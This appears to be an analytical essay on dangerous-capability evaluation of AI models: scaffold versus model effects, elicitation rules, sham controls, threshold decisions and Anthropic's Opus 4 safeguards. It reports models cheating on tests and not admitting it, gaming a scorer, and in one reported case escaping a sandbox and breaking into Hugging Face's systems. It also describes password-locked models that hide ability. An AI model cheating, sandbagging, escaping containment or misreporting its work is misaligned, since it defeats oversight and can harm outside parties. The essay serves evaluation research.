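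These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and several of the companies published prompts, transcripts or results that weakened their own case. The interests matter more for the choice of comparison. In his later post, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, though he accepts that Mythos is almost certainly more powerful in general. He counts three published FreeBSD flaws for each side, and five to one in AISLE's favour in an OpenSSL release. These counts leave out how long each side searched, how much it spent and how many false reports it produced.

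### A test that would separate the model from the system

Let A be Anthropic's scaffold and B be AISLE's. The public argument mostly compares Mythos in A with a small model in B. That difference has two parts:

μ(Mythos, A) − μ(small, B) = [μ(Mythos, A) − μ(small, A)] + [μ(small, A) − μ(small, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the model in Anthropic's scaffold, and the second is the effect of the scaffold on the small model. Estimating either one requires running the small model in Anthropic's scaffold. A full factorial design would add Mythos in AISLE's scaffold, to show whether Mythos gains as much from AISLE's filtering as a small model does. It should also include Opus 4.6 or another strong public model, because a small model may fail in Anthropic's scaffold only because it is bad at using tools.

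Every combination of model and scaffold should start from the whole codebase, with no file, function or hint chosen by someone who knows the answer. The codebases should contain flaws found after the models' training ended, and the developers of both scaffolds should not know which flaws will be scored. *SWE-Test* (2026) already runs seven models in several scaffolds to compare how well they find flaws, but it uses one trial per task and does not include Mythos.

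Budgets have to be equal in dollars rather than in number of runs. If each combination of model and scaffold gets $20,000 per codebase, about what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, a cheap model can read every file many times while Mythos reads the most promising ones. The evaluator should also record results at smaller budgets, since the ranking may change. Expert review has to be limited too. For example, each combination could submit its 40 highest-confidence reports to security experts who don't know where the reports came from. A scaffold that produces thousands of false alarms would then lose some of its 40 places to them.

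Each codebase should appear in a flawed and a patched version, mixed with ordinary files in which experts have found no flaws. A combination succeeds on a flaw only if it reports it in the flawed version and not in the patched one, so a detector that flags everything would fail. The test also needs many more flaws than the two that dominated the argument in April. With about 95 flaws per combination, the evaluator would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Testing every combination on the same flaws would usually reduce the number needed.

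The evaluator should score exploit development separately, giving every combination the same confirmed flaws to start from. Otherwise, a model that finds few flaws but exploits them well could get the same score as one that finds many and can't exploit any.

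## Elicitation rules and safety thresholds: the cost of estimating too high or too low

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview was about how much credit belonged to the model and how much to the system around it. A developer deciding how strictly to guard a model needs to know whether anyone could use it to cause severe harm. A sham condition can settle an argument about credit without changing the developer's decision, but discovering a leaked answer file can reverse that decision.

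### What current rules ask of evaluators

Most elicitation rules are mainly meant to keep evaluators from underestimating a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The Commission says that signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and test the model with scaffolds and tools like those its users are likely to have. They must also give evaluators enough time, with 20 working days as a guide for most tests, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

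That clause does not mention bugs that make a model look stronger, though other parts of the Code could catch some of them. The Code requires internally valid evaluations, and developers must send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if a leak affected 10% of runs, there would be a 59% chance that none of five samples came from an affected run.

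METR's elicitation guidelines, from March 2024, call a failure spurious if its cause is easy to remove and has little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a crash or a truncated instruction. The evaluator should fix a spurious failure or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the failure counts. Some failures have an easy fix that would cause trouble on other tasks, as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can fix such a failure during the final test, or work on it beforehand using practice tasks and count whatever failures remain.

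METR's guidelines make it much harder to discount a success than a failure. An evaluator who suspects a spurious success should change and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug, or if a new human test shows that the task has become significantly easier. METR also treats a large drop in the score after reruns as evidence of gaming, because a developer who wants a low score could declare the model's successes spurious. These rules are a sensible precaution, but they push scores upwards. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

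Two other documents pay more attention to experimental design. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage and report both negative and positive results. Without the negative results, readers can't tell whether a successful scaffold was the only one tried or the best of fifty. NAAIMES similarly asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. It also recommends setting aside two to five tasks for free experimentation, separate from the tuning and reporting sets. It warns that elicitation can go wrong in both directions, by missing abilities or by overfitting. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

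The US standards agency NIST covers agents in its draft AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice, because agents may look up the answers. The draft also recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers.

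Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should require several runs of each task, partly because agents that fail unpredictably are harder to deploy safely than agents that always fail on the same tasks. But unpredictable failure is better for an attacker who can retry, and evaluators can't distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single run of each task.

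### What developers reported

*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025. Anthropic reported flexible token limits, repeated attempts and tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which rarely refuse. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per hacking challenge, but did not specify which evaluations used each of its other techniques. Google DeepMind gave its agents 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. The institute found nothing relevant from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done more than they published, but outsiders could not check.

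The leading developers' 2025 frameworks set similar aims. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that approximate the full capability an adversary could extract, using suitable scaffolding and a model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also calls for scaffolding, so that the tests cover systems people are likely to build with the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, assumed that attackers might steal a model or get around its safeguards, so it required tests on versions without safety training.

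### Why sham arms are missing

None of these rules seems to require a sham condition, and no published dangerous capability evaluation appears to have used a sham scaffold. The closest case is the Prism experiment on blackmail, but it tested how GPT-4.1 tends to behave rather than what it can do.

Trials of whether AI helps people plan an attack usually have a control group whose members can use the internet but not the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trial in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the other group.) The internet is the right comparison for measuring added danger because attackers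 already have it. Adding a control group with a sham chatbot would help explain the gain, but would not change how dangerous the gain is.

A sham scaffold is worth running when the decision concerns the scaffold itself. Suppose an evaluator has built an agent that is good at breaking into servers and must decide whether to publish its prompts. If irrelevant text of the same length works equally well, keeping the prompts secret doesn't protect anyone, since attackers can get the same result with almost any text. If the real prompts do much better, publishing them would give attackers something they may not have. A developer considering blocking a tool for all users would also want to know whether that tool makes a difference.

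### Which findings change the danger estimate

A score fairly estimates danger if an attacker could get the same help against a real target, where nobody knows the answer in advance. By that test, a gain from irrelevant text or extra attempts counts in full. The sham control rules out one explanation of the gain, but an attacker could still reach the capability.

| Why the score rose | Could an attacker get the same benefit? | Effect on the danger estimate |
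|---|---|---|
| Any text of the same length works as well | Yes | None |
| More attempts or tokens | Yes, if they can pay and can recognise a success | None, up to their budget |
| Exemplars matched to the task | Only if they can identify the type of problem | Too high for attackers who cannot |
| A hint from someone who knew the answer | No | Too high |
| Leaked answers | Only if the real target's answer is public too | Usually too high |
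| A loophole in the scoring | Rarely | Usually too high |
| Choosing the best scaffold on the test tasks | Only the part of the gain that was not luck | Too high by the part that was |

Whether a loophole should count as a success can depend on the danger being estimated. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents had to exploit a specified flaw in a server. GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. The result overstates GPT-4o's ability to exploit that flaw. But somebody who only wants to knock a poorly protected server offline could do the same thing, so an evaluator estimating that danger should count it.

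Some cheating reveals a greater danger than the test was built to measure. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment through an unknown flaw, broken into Hugging Face's systems, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores were worthless as a measure of skill at the original tasks, but deleting those runs would have discarded the most important result, which was direct evidence that the models could attack a real company.

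Evaluators can test for inflated scores directly. CAISI describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no agent could solve honestly. These versions serve as a negative control, since any success must come from cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Scale AI instead blocked Hugging Face after finding that models were looking up benchmark answers there, and the models' accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

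Reading the logs is also essential. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in some of its cyber tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked afterwards. The institute's staff review the transcripts of all published capability evaluations by hand and know of no successful cheating in the published results. They accept that manual review may become less effective as models find subtler ways to cheat.

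### When to act on an uncertain estimate

Even a clean score leaves doubt about whether a model is over a threshold. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that its reachable capability is over. L_false is the loss from applying stronger safeguards to a model that didn't need them. L_miss is the extra loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L_false, and the expected loss from not acting is p × L_miss. A developer who wants the smaller expected loss should act when

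p × L_miss ≥ (1 − p) × L_false,

which is the same as

p ≥ L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once p reaches 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten decisions to act would be needless, but the harm prevented by the tenth would equal the total harm done by those nine.

L_miss includes only harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would stop only half the harm, L_miss falls from 9 to 4.5, and the cut-off rises to 1/5.5, or about 18%. Less effective safeguards are therefore harder to justify, even when the threat is severe.

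Threshold policies often imply, without stating it, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. METR (2024) gives the example of a safety case that requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. If that confidence level is treated as the probability that the model is below the threshold, which strictly it is not, the policy is to act once the probability that the model is above the threshold reaches 5%. This treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

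### How the elicitation gap shifts the decision

Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of a set of break-in tasks, with a standard error of 6 points. Stronger safeguards are required at 50%, and the developer adds them if there is at least a 10% chance that the true score is over that threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance is only 0.6%, so no action seems necessary.

But the attacker may build a better scaffold than the evaluator did. Suppose past experience suggests that better elicitation would add 8 points, give or take 6. The best estimate of reachable capability becomes 43%, and the combined uncertainty is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points. The probability that reachable capability is over the threshold is now about 20%, so the developer should act.

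The same figures show why a sham result and a leak lead to different decisions:

| What the evaluator knows | Estimate of reachable capability | Probability of being over 50% | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured score only | 35% | 0.6% | No |
| Better elicitation would probably add 8 points | 43% | 20% | Yes |
| In addition, a sham scaffold scores as well as the real one | 43% | 20% | Yes |
| In addition, 10 of the measured points came from leaked answers | 33% | 2% | No |

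The last two rows are alternatives, and each builds on the second row.

A developer can also express this as a safety margin, by acting when the measured score comes within a certain distance of the threshold. For measurement error alone, the margin is 1.28 × 6 ≈ 8 points, because 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The developer would act from a score of 42%. Including the elicitation gap, the margin is 8 + 1.28 × 8.5 ≈ 19 points, and the developer would act from 31%. More than half of that margin comes from uncertainty, which the evaluator can reduce by running more tasks and trying more scaffolds.

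The safety margin should enter the calculation only once. An evaluator who follows METR's guidelines may already have counted some failed runs as successes. If someone else then adds a generous elicitation gap, a manager compares the upper end of the interval with the threshold, and the threshold was set low as a precaution, four people have allowed for the same risk. The result may look like a measurement of danger when most of it comes from these repeated allowances. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leaving the decision rule to account for the consequences of estimating too high or too low.

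Developers can also delay the decision and test further. In the example, acting immediately has an expected loss of 0.8 × L_false, since the safeguards have an 80% chance of being needless. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it would be worth waiting for if the loss from the delay were less than 0.8 × L_false. A realistic test is worth less because it can be wrong. In its protocol, METR suggests that when the result of a cheap early test crosses a threshold, developers often pause and build better tests before spending heavily on a risk that may not exist. METR also warns that a company under pressure could design the new tests to produce the answer it wants, and recommends scrutiny by independent experts.

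### How large a margin to allow

An early attempt to measure the elicitation gap used training compute as its unit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the factor by which a developer would have to increase the compute used in pre-training to improve a benchmark score by the same amount. Suppose ten times the compute adds 12 points to a model's score, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A scaffold that adds 8 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

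10^(8/12) ≈ 4.6.

Epoch AI surveyed techniques for using tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing between answers and improving training data. Typical gains were 5- to 30-fold. Setting up a technique never cost as much as a tenth of what pre-training had cost, and in many cases it cost under a thousandth, though some techniques made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run. Epoch AI concluded that safety policies need a buffer for improvements that people discover after a model's release.

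The survey's 2023 figures are a poor guide to the margin for a current model. Researchers had usually tested each technique on benchmarks that suited it. The gains also can't be multiplied, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. Developers now train their models to reason step by step and use tools, so part of what a scaffold once added is already in the model. The survey still shows why a small buffer in compute can be misleading. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 called for a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that includes better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. A single technique from the low end of Epoch AI's range would have improved a model more than that fourfold rise.

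In a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores either 33% or 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold, which suggests a margin of 29 points. With a threshold of 50%, the choice of scaffold would have decided whether the model crossed it. But the higher score came from the top of a public leaderboard, so it probably includes some selection bias, and the scaffold behind it may also have used a far larger budget than a simple one.

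Later comparisons between competent scaffolds found much smaller gaps. METR found no significant gain from Claude Code or Codex, and Liu and Han found a gap of about 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Those results come mostly from ordinary programming, where the strongest models already solve most tasks. Large gaps still occur when a scaffold suits a model badly. Kimi K3's scores, for example, differed by 18 points between two scaffolds.

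The right margin therefore depends on what the evaluator has already tried. Someone who has run several good scaffolds, read the failed runs and fixed the obvious faults can defend a margin of a few points on familiar tasks. Someone who has run only one scaffold needs a margin closer to 20 or 30 points, because they don't know whether their model is like Kimi. An essay on AI companies' practices, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that a company with a private scaffold also run the same model in the strongest relevant open-source scaffold. This takes little work and would catch many of the bad mismatches between model and scaffold.

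METR's guidelines mention a stricter check, a positive control for elicitation. A developer trains a model to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators then run their whole procedure without the password, and should get the same score that the model gets with the password. If they don't, they might also miss abilities that a real model fails to show. METR did not require this check. Passing it would be encouraging but incomplete evidence, because abilities hidden by deliberate training may be easier to recover than abilities that only an ingenious scaffold would bring out.

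The margin also has to last until the next assessment. The Code of Practice asks developers to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. They must update their report if a model gains new tools or more computation. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. A developer who retests every month can justify a smaller margin than one who retests twice a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the margin has to cover everything people may learn to do with them, because nobody can recall the copies.

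### What each kind of error costs

People who worry most about missed dangers point out that a developer can correct an estimate that is too high more easily than one that is too low. A company can remove a needless safeguard next month, but it cannot undo a release of dangerous weights or an epidemic. Evaluators also have weeks and a fixed budget, whereas attackers may have years. METR concedes in its guidelines that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically.

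The case against excessive caution is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. CSIS reports that systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. If a false alarm keeps a model from defenders while attackers have a similar one, the restriction may lead to successful attacks, and L_false then includes that harm as well as lost sales.

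False alarms also damage trust. If a company repeatedly announces that a model may be dangerous and nothing happens, customers, regulators and its own staff may ignore later warnings. Security staff who guard a harmless model can't spend that time on a dangerous one. These harms are hard to measure, and they are easy to leave out because they are spread over many people and decisions.

Much of this disagreement is easier to manage when developers set a separate probability threshold for each safeguard. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 99 units, needless monitoring for misuse a loss of 1, and needlessly withholding the model a loss of 50. If both measures would prevent the same harm, monitoring is justified at a probability of 1/100 (1%) or higher, and withholding at 50/149 (about 34%) or higher. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 30% should then agree to release the model with monitoring.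 If monitoring would prevent less harm than withholding, the developer has to compare the remaining risk with the extra loss from withholding.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had prepared. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was over the threshold. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless testing ruled this out.

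In one test, participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had guessed beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was only slightly below 2.8 and came from a small trial. A better prompt or a more skilled user could easily have pushed it above 2.8.

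The decision rule supports Anthropic's choice if the burden of the safeguards was small enough. The safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate models that scan conversations and block a narrow range of material about such weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that an earlier version of these classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by 23.7%. That burden is noticeable but tiny compared with a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Even a probability of 1% could justify it, provided that the safeguards worked and an attacker could not simply use another company's unguarded model. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards later if further tests cleared the model.

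A weakness of Anthropic's decision is that "we cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 1% or 40%, since no finite set of tests can rule out every scaffold. Anthropic published neither a probability nor an estimate of the consequences of a false alarm, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the decision was. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

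Later evidence has not settled whether the concern about models of that generation was justified. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 frontier models on whether people could complete a series of practical steps. Writing a plan is evidently easier than carrying it out, and the trial should lower the estimated probability that these models were over the threshold. But the trial does not rule out a moderate effect, and a developer who applies safeguards when that probability is 1% needs much stronger evidence before removing them.
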